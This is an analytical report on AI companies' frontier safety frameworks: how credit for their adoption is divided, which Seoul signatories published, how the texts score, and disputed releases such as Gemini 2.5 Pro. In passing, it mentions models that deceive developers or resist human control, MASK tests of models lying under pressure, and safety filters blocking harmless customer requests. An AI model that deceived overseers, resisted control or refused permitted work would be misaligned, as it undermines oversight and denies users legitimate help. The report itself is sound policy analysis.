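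Evaluators also risk counting the same influence twice. If METR persuaded Anthropic to adopt a framework and Anthropic's example then led OpenAI to adopt one, both METR and Anthropic would have contributed to OpenAI's framework. But part of METR's influence on OpenAI would have passed through Anthropic, so giving each of them full credit would count that part twice.

### The companies that came after Seoul

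Governments have a stronger claim to credit for the next group of companies. A METR list dated 8 February 2025, the month of the Paris summit deadline, included the first three companies as well as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Companies that were only copying one another would have had no particular reason to publish by the deadline.

Britain and South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, deserve much of the credit for turning a practice of three companies into a public promise by many. Without that promise, some of the companies that followed would probably have published their frameworks later or not at all. But its deadline wasn't enough by itself, since METR's count of published frameworks was still well below the number of signatories in December 2025. Something inside each company must also have affected whether it published.

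The advocates can still claim a share, because the companies promised governments much the same kind of policy that METR had described in 2023. But their share is hard to separate from the governments'. The British government had been developing its own version of the idea and was a separate cause of adoption, but it has also supported the advocates. METR has since become a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute and lists it among its funders.

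### Other reasons to adopt

A company might also publish a framework because it expects regulation. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry, so a company could publish a framework to influence a future law as well as to prepare for it. This explanation fits 2023 well, when the White House and the British government were both asking companies for commitments. It fits early 2025 less well, at least for American companies, because the political mood had moved away from safety. By then, companies may have been publishing more to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public deadline.

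A company may publish a framework for the sake of its reputation, whether or not it intends to follow it. Karnofsky expects that a company that made commitments only to look good would abandon them once they became burdensome. When published, its framework could look the same as one from a company that intended to keep its commitments.

Customer demand is a less convincing explanation for adoption. A large corporate buyer might want to see a safety policy before signing a contract, but according to Karnofsky, Anthropic's customers complained when its safety filters blocked harmless requests, and some asked for exemptions. They were not asking for stricter safeguards, though they may have liked the idea of a careful supplier.

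Employees probably mattered more. Karnofsky thinks frameworks have most of their effect through people inside a company who take them seriously, and that outside pressure can lead an indifferent company to hire such people. This makes it difficult to separate the employees' influence from the advocates'. Both groups also include supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one of the movement's conferences, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. That doesn't show what Anthropic's staff believed in 2023, but it suggests that the advocates had an unusually receptive audience there. It also makes it more likely that Anthropic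 would have reached a similar policy without them.

### Conflicts of interest

Karnofsky discloses at the start of *We're Not Ready* that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His biography at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discloses the same conflicts.

In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (April 2024), he wrote that he was leaving Open Philanthropy because he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and wanted to end confusion about his role. He said his marriage made that confusion more of a problem. He stayed on the funder's board for the time being.

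Replying to a reader, he said that his wife did not currently plan to sell or donate all her shares, and that he could not claim to be impartial even if she did. He believed that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of those shares, if it affected them at all. He had earlier said that 80% of her Anthropic equity, but none of her OpenAI equity, was pledged to charity, and that the pledge was not legally binding. Transformer calculated that such a pledge by an Anthropic co-founder would be worth about $5.4 billion, using Forbes's estimate of each founder's stake and the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. The remaining 20% would be worth more than $1 billion.

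Karnofsky began spending much of his time advising Anthropic on its RSP about a year after the company adopted it. That would have been around autumn 2024, a few months before Anthropic hired him. Anthropic did not announce the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune. His account is most useful where he admits mistakes, such as helping to set security goals that proved unachievable.

There are other personal ties between the funder and the groups it might want to assess. Joe Carlsmith announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, though his new job was to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, not its safety framework. Ajeya Cotra, whom Open Philanthropy described as a senior research analyst in 2023, now works at METR. Such moves are common in a small field and don't show that anyone acted improperly, but they make it harder to find a knowledgeable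 judge with no connection to the parties.

The financial ties may extend to the funder's main donors. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. The site is unofficial, so an evaluator should confirm the figure with the couple before relying on it. If the report is right, the transfer would reduce their personal interest in the stake, but the money available for their philanthropy could still depend on Anthropic's value.

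Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) may also come to depend more on people at Anthropic. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Semafor calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for new giving from AI wealth. This dependence would give it a reason to speak well of Anthropic's framework, although so far it has not claimed the framework as its own success.

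### Three funders and one framework

Funders' claims can add up to more than the total benefit even when each claim is honest. Suppose a company's adoption of a framework is worth 100 units of benefit. One funder paid the nonprofit that designed the policy, another paid for tests of dangerous capabilities, and a third paid for advice to governments. If each funder reports all 100 units, together they report 300.

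Now suppose an evaluator estimates a 40% chance that the company would have adopted an equally good framework anyway, which leaves 60 units to explain. The evaluator credits half of those to the company's staff and to governments, and the other 30 to the funded advocates. The funders agree to divide these 30 units according to the importance of what each paid for. All of these numbers are invented.

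| Funder | What it paid for | Original claim | Agreed share | Credit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Designing the policy | 100 | 50% | 15 |
| B | Testing models | 100 | 30% | 9 |
| C | Advising governments | 100 | 20% | 6 |
| **Total** | | **300** | **100%** | **30** |

If Funder A spent $1.25 million, the size of Open Philanthropy's second grant to ARC, its original claim implies a cost of $12,500 per unit. After the division, the cost is about $83,000 per unit, and a grant that looked like a bargain may look worse than something else the funder could have supported.

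The funders' original claims may have been honest. If all three grants were necessary, removing any one would have prevented the adoption, so each funder could truthfully claim full credit, and the claims would add up to three times the adoption's value. If any one grant would have been enough, removing a single grant would have changed nothing, so each funder's counterfactual credit would be zero, as would the total.

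Agreed shares avoid both results, but they are still a matter of judgement. In this example, the estimate of what would have happened anyway can matter more than the negotiation between funders. Raising Funder A's share from 50% to 60% increases its credit from 15 units to 18. If its share stays at 50%, raising the estimated chance that the company would have adopted the framework anyway from 40% to 80% cuts its credit from 15 units to 5.

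## Which companies published, when, and what the texts commit them to

Evaluators need to know how much adoption there was before they can divide the credit for it. Fewer companies published a framework than promised one, and the published texts differ so much that counting them only partly measures adoption.

### What the Seoul commitments required

The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their frameworks. They also agreed on what the frameworks would cover. The commitments, as the UK government announced them, have eight numbered paragraphs on managing risk, accountability and transparency.

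Most of the detail concerns managing risk. Each company would assess its models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would explain how it chose its thresholds for intolerable risk and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It would describe how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. According to a note at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

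The companies promised to adhere to these commitments and to assign the necessary roles and resources. They also promised to report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details, and to explain what part outsiders played, if any, in judging their frameworks and their adherence.

The companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why. The commitments included no penalty for missing the deadline. They also included no official judge of the results, so the record of who complied comes from outside trackers.

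### Who published

The UK government added more companies to its official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. The four newcomers were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, based on a comparison of the original sixteen names with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of signatories and their documents. The table gives the status of all twenty at the end of 2025.

| Status | Original signatories | Later signatories |
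|---|---|---|
| Framework published by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | |
| Framework published by March 2025 at the latest | Cohere, Naver | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Draft at the deadline, finished framework in August 2025 | xAI | |
| Document of another kind | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

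NVIDIA was the last of the twelve to publish. An earlier version of METR's list still showed it without a framework when the other eleven had already published. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as the kind of framework the companies promised.

Some of the companies that published no framework had been enthusiastic in Seoul. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes Inflection AI's co-founder Reid Hoffman looking forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. Inflection never published one that METR could list. Even a company that no longer trained frontier models had promised to publish a document, and it could have used that document to explain that the other commitments didn't apply,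 since they cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

Mistral's absence matters more because it is Europe's leading AI developer. It came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' conduct as well as their policies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral replied that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly and let customers build in their own safety controls. Open release makes some safeguards harder to enforce, but it doesn't prevent a company from writing a framework. Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 model in 2024 and still published a framework before the Paris deadline.

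The list seems to have changed little in the months after METR's December 2025 count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI, lists the same six companies without a framework, and the version that lists them also mentions an event of February 2026. Much of the activity in 2026 has been revision. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's RSP up to version 3.4, four versions after the one released in February. Twelve is therefore a sound figure for the end of 2025, but a company may have joined or left the list since.

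### How the success rate depends on the denominator

By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen signatories (63%) had published a safety framework. Including the four newcomers, the total was twelve of twenty (60%). Counting IBM's and Samsung's documents would raise that to 70%.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so a funder asking what the pledge achieved should exclude them. Of the remaining thirteen companies, seven (54%) published new frameworks, and some of those seven might have published anyway.

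Someone more interested in risk might give more weight to the companies closest to the frontier, because their models are most likely to become dangerous first. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could count for five points each, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu two each, and the other thirteen signatories one each. These weights are invented, but they show how much the choice of weights matters.

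| Companies counted | Published | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original signatories, finished frameworks only, March 2025 | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| Original signatories, December 2025 | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Original signatories that had no framework before Seoul | 7 of 13 | 54% |
| All signatories, December 2025 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| All signatories, weighted | 26 of 36 | 72% |
| All signatories plus Alibaba and DeepSeek, weighted | 26 of 40 | 65% |

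The last row includes two large Chinese developers that neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Each gets two points. Any rate based only on signatories leaves out companies that made no promises, so it overstates how far the practice has spread.

The weighted rate is the best of these for judging how much frontier development a framework covers, but it overstates progress toward the race to the top that advocates hope for. The companies with the most weight were also the first to adopt a framework, and a race to the top would have to bring in the others as well.

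### The Midas Project's tracker

All these rates count any published framework as a success. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, applied a stricter test to the original sixteen companies. In its Seoul Tracker, it gave each company a letter grade based on what it calls the five key components of the commitment.

On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled all the components. By this standard, the success rate was six of sixteen, or 38%. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Six of the original signatories had published no framework for severe risks, so about four companies must have published something but fallen short. Meta and xAI were among these.

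The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including those with better grades. It credited many of the frameworks, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with covering the dangers that safety researchers had warned about most, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

The grades depend heavily on the grader's judgement. The tracker's creator asked readers not to take them too seriously and described them as one opinionated view of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. He had hoped for much better results. He saw little urgency or rigour in the supposed race to the top, and he thought the frameworks were a poor testbed for regulation because they differed mainly in how vague they were.

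Since then the Midas Project has put more of its effort into tracking changes to company policies and violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher summarises that work for the group's newsletter and predicts that the rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest. The Midas Project campaigns for stronger rules, so its predictions deserve more caution than its record of dates, which anyone can check.

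### xAI's two missed deadlines

xAI's status depends more than any other company's on the day of the count. It signed in Seoul, where its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the commitments would help to lay the foundation for regulation. In February 2025 it published a draft framework. Gallagher describes the draft as largely placeholders, and METR still labelled it a draft in its March 2025 count of twelve frameworks. A tracker that counts documents would record xAI as on time, whereas one that counts finished policies would record it as late.

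xAI then gave itself until 10 May 2025 to publish a final version, and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the Midas Project's findings. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) was still urging xAI to bring its draft up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the same month. By Stelling and colleagues' account, Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack ability that xAI had set in its own draft.

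The finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, 191 days after the Seoul deadline and 102 days after xAI's own deadline. xAI (2025) replaced the draft's capability thresholds with two numerical limits on how its models could behave. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers under pressure to lie.

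xAI has replaced the document twice more. xAI's version of December 2025 was written to comply with a new California law. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promised to release a model only if it judged the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety. The part of the document that explains how it will make this decision doesn't give a number for either of the earlier limits.

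The Seoul deadline did affect xAI, since it is hard to see why else the company would publish a page of placeholders that week. But that page was not yet a policy, and xAI published the finished framework only after months of public criticism, when laws requiring such documents were also on the way. The timing alone can't show which of these pressures mattered most.

### What the twelve texts contain

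*New voluntary commitments*, a forum post written when the companies signed in Seoul, warned that a company could publish a basically meaningless framework without people noticing. Its author thought most discussion covered only which companies had safety plans.

METR's *Common Elements* goes further by recording which of nine elements each framework contains. The table gives the results from METR's December 2025 edition.

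| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---:|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards when a model is deployed | 12 | |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
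| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | |

In every framework, the company describes its safeguards, says who is accountable and promises to update the document. These are the easiest elements for a company to include. The frameworks most often omit elements that could stop a project or reveal a reason to stop it.

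Three of the twelve companies set no capability thresholds, although thresholds were central to the Seoul commitments. Cohere's framework deals mostly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, which are serious harms but not the catastrophes that frameworks were supposed to address. Cohere said it left out risks such as self-replicating models because research on how likely they are was not mature enough.

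Only six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six companies also passed the Midas Project's test, but Meta failed it. METR recorded whether each element was present, and it doesn't treat inclusion in its list as an endorsement.

Two companies can also define the same element quite differently. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biological weapons at meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the standard from weakening as public AI tools improve. Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Under that wording, a model might stay below the threshold because a competitor had already released one that gave the same help. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards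 across the whole industry.

The frameworks also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that resist human control. G42's covers only biological threats and cyberattacks. METR's table gives both companies full marks for thresholds.

### A vague clause and a checkable one

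Some clauses are worded so that people outside the company can tell whether it has kept them, and others are not. xAI's August 2025 framework contains good examples of both.

| | Vague clause | Checkable clause |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" |
| When it applies | When xAI decides that running the system would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of a catastrophe | Before xAI deploys a system |
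| What would break it | Nothing, because xAI only says it may act | Deploying a system that lies half the time or more on the test |

An outsider with access to the model can run MASK and compare the result with the limit. xAI's limit for biology and chemistry is just as precise, but it uses an internal set of questions, so outsiders can't check the company's figure and have to trust it.

A checkable clause can still be weak. A model that lied 49% of the time under pressure would pass xAI's test, though few people would call it honest. But because xAI set a numerical limit, critics can debate whether it is the right one and notice if a model exceeds it, which they can't do with a promise that xAI "may" shut a system down.

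Other companies have qualified their promises in ways that are almost as hard to test. Meta limits its protection against theft of its most dangerous models to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company can always say that an expensive safeguard was not commercially practicable. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

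### From a rubric to a score

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) appeared before most of these texts existed. It proposes grading a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria, in three categories that roughly follow the three parts of the Seoul commitments. Effectiveness is whether the framework would keep risks low if the company followed it, and one criterion in this category covers the evidence behind the framework's thresholds, tests and safeguards. Adherence is whether the company is likely to follow the framework. Assurance is whether outsiders can be confident in both.

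The rubric assesses the quality of each element, which METR's table leaves out. One of its criteria is how difficult the framework would be to follow, so a company could earn a better grade there by promising less, but it would then deserve a worse grade for effectiveness. The three authors proposed the rubric but did not grade any company with it.

In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve company frameworks on each of 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier model of AI risk management that drew on practices in aviation, nuclear power and banking. Siméon Campos, who led the work on that model, also co-wrote the study.

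The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds out what could go wrong, including dangers nobody has listed yet.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures whether a model is near that limit.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards and monitoring after release.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what the public is told.

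Each criterion comes with a checklist. The one for risk tolerance requires a framework to state the most risk the company will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from a biological weapon or an amount of economic damage from a cyberattack. The researchers gave a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0%, one that covers part of it in little detail gets 25%, and one that covers it thoroughly apart from minor gaps gets 75%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

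One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The team weighted the criteria by importance within each dimension and gave the four dimensions equal weight, so Anthropic's overall score was:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%

Anthropic had the highest score, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon had 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, from May 2025, not the version now in force.

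The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores as if they belonged to one framework. If one company scored 75% on security and 0% on audits, and another did the reverse, each would average 37.5%, but their peer ceiling would be 75%. For the twelve frameworks, the peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median score.

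| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

A company could improve its framework a great deal by copying commitments its competitors have already made. Improvement is easiest in governance, where other industries offer plenty of examples to follow. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audits of risk management.

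A framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would still have three gaps. No company scored above 10% for a process to discover new kinds of risk, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. For models that might escape human control, most companies described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would have in place.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. A criterion of average weight makes up about 1.5% of the total, so if a second grader gave a company 50% instead of 25% on one of them, its overall score would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. Three such disagreements would reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, or of Meta and Google DeepMind. The gap between Anthropic's 34% and the median of 18% is much harder to explain by one grader's judgement.

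### Do the scores reward borrowed wording?

A sceptic could object that the study measures how closely an AI company's framework resembles a risk manual from a bank or a nuclear plant. A company could raise its score by appointing a chief risk officer in name only and defining its "risk tolerance", without changing how it tests its models. Those industries also learned from decades of accidents with fairly well-understood technology, and their methods may not suit models whose abilities surprise their developers.

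Stelling and colleagues accept part of this objection. They describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They chose the benchmark because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. In their view, the lack of experience with AI accidents makes planning ahead more important, since some possible harms would be irreversible and leave no chance to learn. The peer ceiling is also a partial answer, because every commitment in it comes from an AI company's own framework.

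Their reply is a better defense of the benchmark than of the ranking. The researchers acknowledge that they checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. Meta scored well for describing how its models could lead to specific catastrophes, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that Meta's threshold for acting was too high. Scoring only the text can therefore reward a clearly written threshold that would let a dangerous model through.

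G42's third place raises a similar problem. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses, so G42 probably knew what its grader was looking for. The framework may still be better than most, and its high governance score may reflect good advice. But G42's rank above Google DeepMind and Microsoft is weak evidence that it manages risk better than they do.

Companies may also have a reason to promise less in writing than they do in practice. Breaking a precise promise can create legal liability, and California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. A vague framework could therefore reflect legal caution as easily as carelessness about safety. Stelling and colleagues answer that this liability is the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide, and that a company that wants credit for a practice should be willing to commit to it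 publicly.

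## Whether companies did what their frameworks say

The detail in a company's framework does not show how carefully the company runs its tests, or whether it runs them at all. Evaluators therefore need evidence of what the company did as well as a good framework, and companies control most of that evidence.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders learn about a company's conduct mainly from what it publishes, usually a model card or system card, which describes a new model's abilities, limits and safety tests. They can also test released models, and occasionally an employee or a journalist reveals something the company had kept private.

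| Promise | What outsiders can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report with each model | The dates of the release and the report | Results the company left out |
| Test for dangerous abilities | The tests and scores the company publishes | How hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities |
| Filter out dangerous requests | Whether their own attempts to get past the filters succeed | Whether a skilled attacker has already succeeded in private |
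| Protect the model against theft | A security policy or certificate | Whether the defences would stop a real thief |
| Stop if safeguards aren't ready | Whether the company released the model | Whether anyone inside thought the safeguards weren't ready |

Dates are the easiest thing to check, so many public disputes are about late or missing reports. This skews the record, because a company that tests carelessly but reports on time may attract less criticism than one that tests carefully but reports late, even though careless testing is more dangerous.

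### The White House commitments

The most systematic check of companies' promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

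The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it limits access to staff who need it, and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports, outside analyses and anything published after 31 December 2024.

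Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scoring involved a fair amount of judgement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments than scores did across companies.

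| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

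There are two figures for model weights because the paper lists Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. The model weight commitment has the lowest average either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three possible points, and at least ten companies earned none.

The highest average is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and so got full marks by default. Leaving out that commitment would lower the overall average to about 47%. Hardly any companies scored on some indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks the White House had listed, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

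A company can score zero because it did nothing, because it did the work without disclosing it, or because the commitment hardly applied to it, since some signatories develop few models of their own. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. But each point for protecting model weights was earned by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

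A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even if the company did something else that contradicted it. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The 53% therefore measures how much companies had publicly documented, and it doesn't mean that they kept about half their promises.

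Applying the figure directly to safety frameworks would also be wrong. The White House asked companies with very different businesses for much the same things, and most of its requests applied regardless of what a model could do. With a framework, an outsider has to establish that a model reached a threshold before asking whether the company responded properly.

The two kinds of promise overlap most on testing and security, which includes protecting model weights. The White House signatories had shown the least evidence of protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before the Seoul deadline, so their scores can't show whether writing a framework made companies more careful or more open.

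### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index covers more recent conduct. The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the latest edition, in July 2026. Its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. xAI also did not answer, for the first time since the index began. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

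Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then gave each company letter grades against fixed standards. They weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed or one harsh grader lowered an average.

The grades for frameworks are based on what a company has published, scored on SaferAI's four dimensions, which Stelling and colleagues also used. The grades for risk assessment come closer to measuring adherence, because the experts consider the tests a company has run. The institute still has to assume that companies' reports are truthful. It doesn't try to assess how well companies protect model weights, because they disclose too little.

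| Company | Framework grade, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F |

In the scorecard's first edition, in late 2024, Anthropic's framework received a D+ and Google DeepMind's a D-, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Anthropic's grade has risen in every edition since. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- without a framework because the experts gave them some credit for signing other commitments and having safety teams.

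Better grades for frameworks did not always come with better grades for testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a B for risk assessment. Seven months later, both had fallen to a C+, while Anthropic's framework grade had risen and OpenAI's was unchanged. If better frameworks reliably led to better testing, the two grades should tend to rise together. But two experts had left the panel and one had joined, and the experts could change their weights between editions, so a change of one or two grade steps isn't strong evidence that the companies' conduct changed.

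Anthropic's B- also combines praise and criticism. The experts praised the company's detailed thresholds and plans for outside review, but one wrote that its retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A company can therefore improve its grade while weakening a commitment that an evaluator cares about.

The experts found that no company had run a human uplift trial, a safer version of Karnofsky's comparison between people with and without a model's help, on the flagship model they assessed. Almost no company, they found, had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Some outside testers took payment from the company whose model they were testing, and several companies disclosed little about whether testers could publish freely.

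The institute has its own position on regulation. After the July 2025 edition, Tegmark said that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and called for binding safety standards. The experts graded independently of him, but his staff chose the indicators and gathered the evidence.

### Four disputed releases and a disputed use

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on its most powerful new models, including safety test results. The Seoul commitments also required it to assess a model's risks before deployment. Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and accused Google of breaking its promises to the US government.

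Google's first explanations differed. On 2 April it told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a dossier from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. The label did not limit who could use the model.

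Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page document "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". It promised a fuller technical report once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. Google decides when a model stops being a preview, so this let it set its own deadline. It released the longer report in late June.

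In August a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google also said it gave the institute the model only after releasing it in March. The institute's test therefore couldn't fulfil a promise to assess the risks before release, although Google's internal tests might have.

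The delay is well documented, but it is much harder to establish what Google's internal tests covered and how rigorous they were. The lawmakers' charge is also more about Google's promises to governments than about its own Frontier Safety Framework. It is better evidence of how seriously Google takes public deadlines than of whether it followed its framework.

In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, and Fortune (2025) treated this as another sign that companies were pulling back on disclosure. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The White House commitments OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, so they probably did not require a report for GPT-4.1.

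OpenAI itself drew the comparison this defence relies on, which weakens it. A model that isn't the company's best could still be dangerous, particularly if more people use it or its safeguards are weaker. The defence also doesn't account for OpenAI publishing the system card for Deep Research, its online research tool, weeks after releasing the tool. Meta published a card with its Llama 4 model, but Fortune found the card about as brief as Google's.

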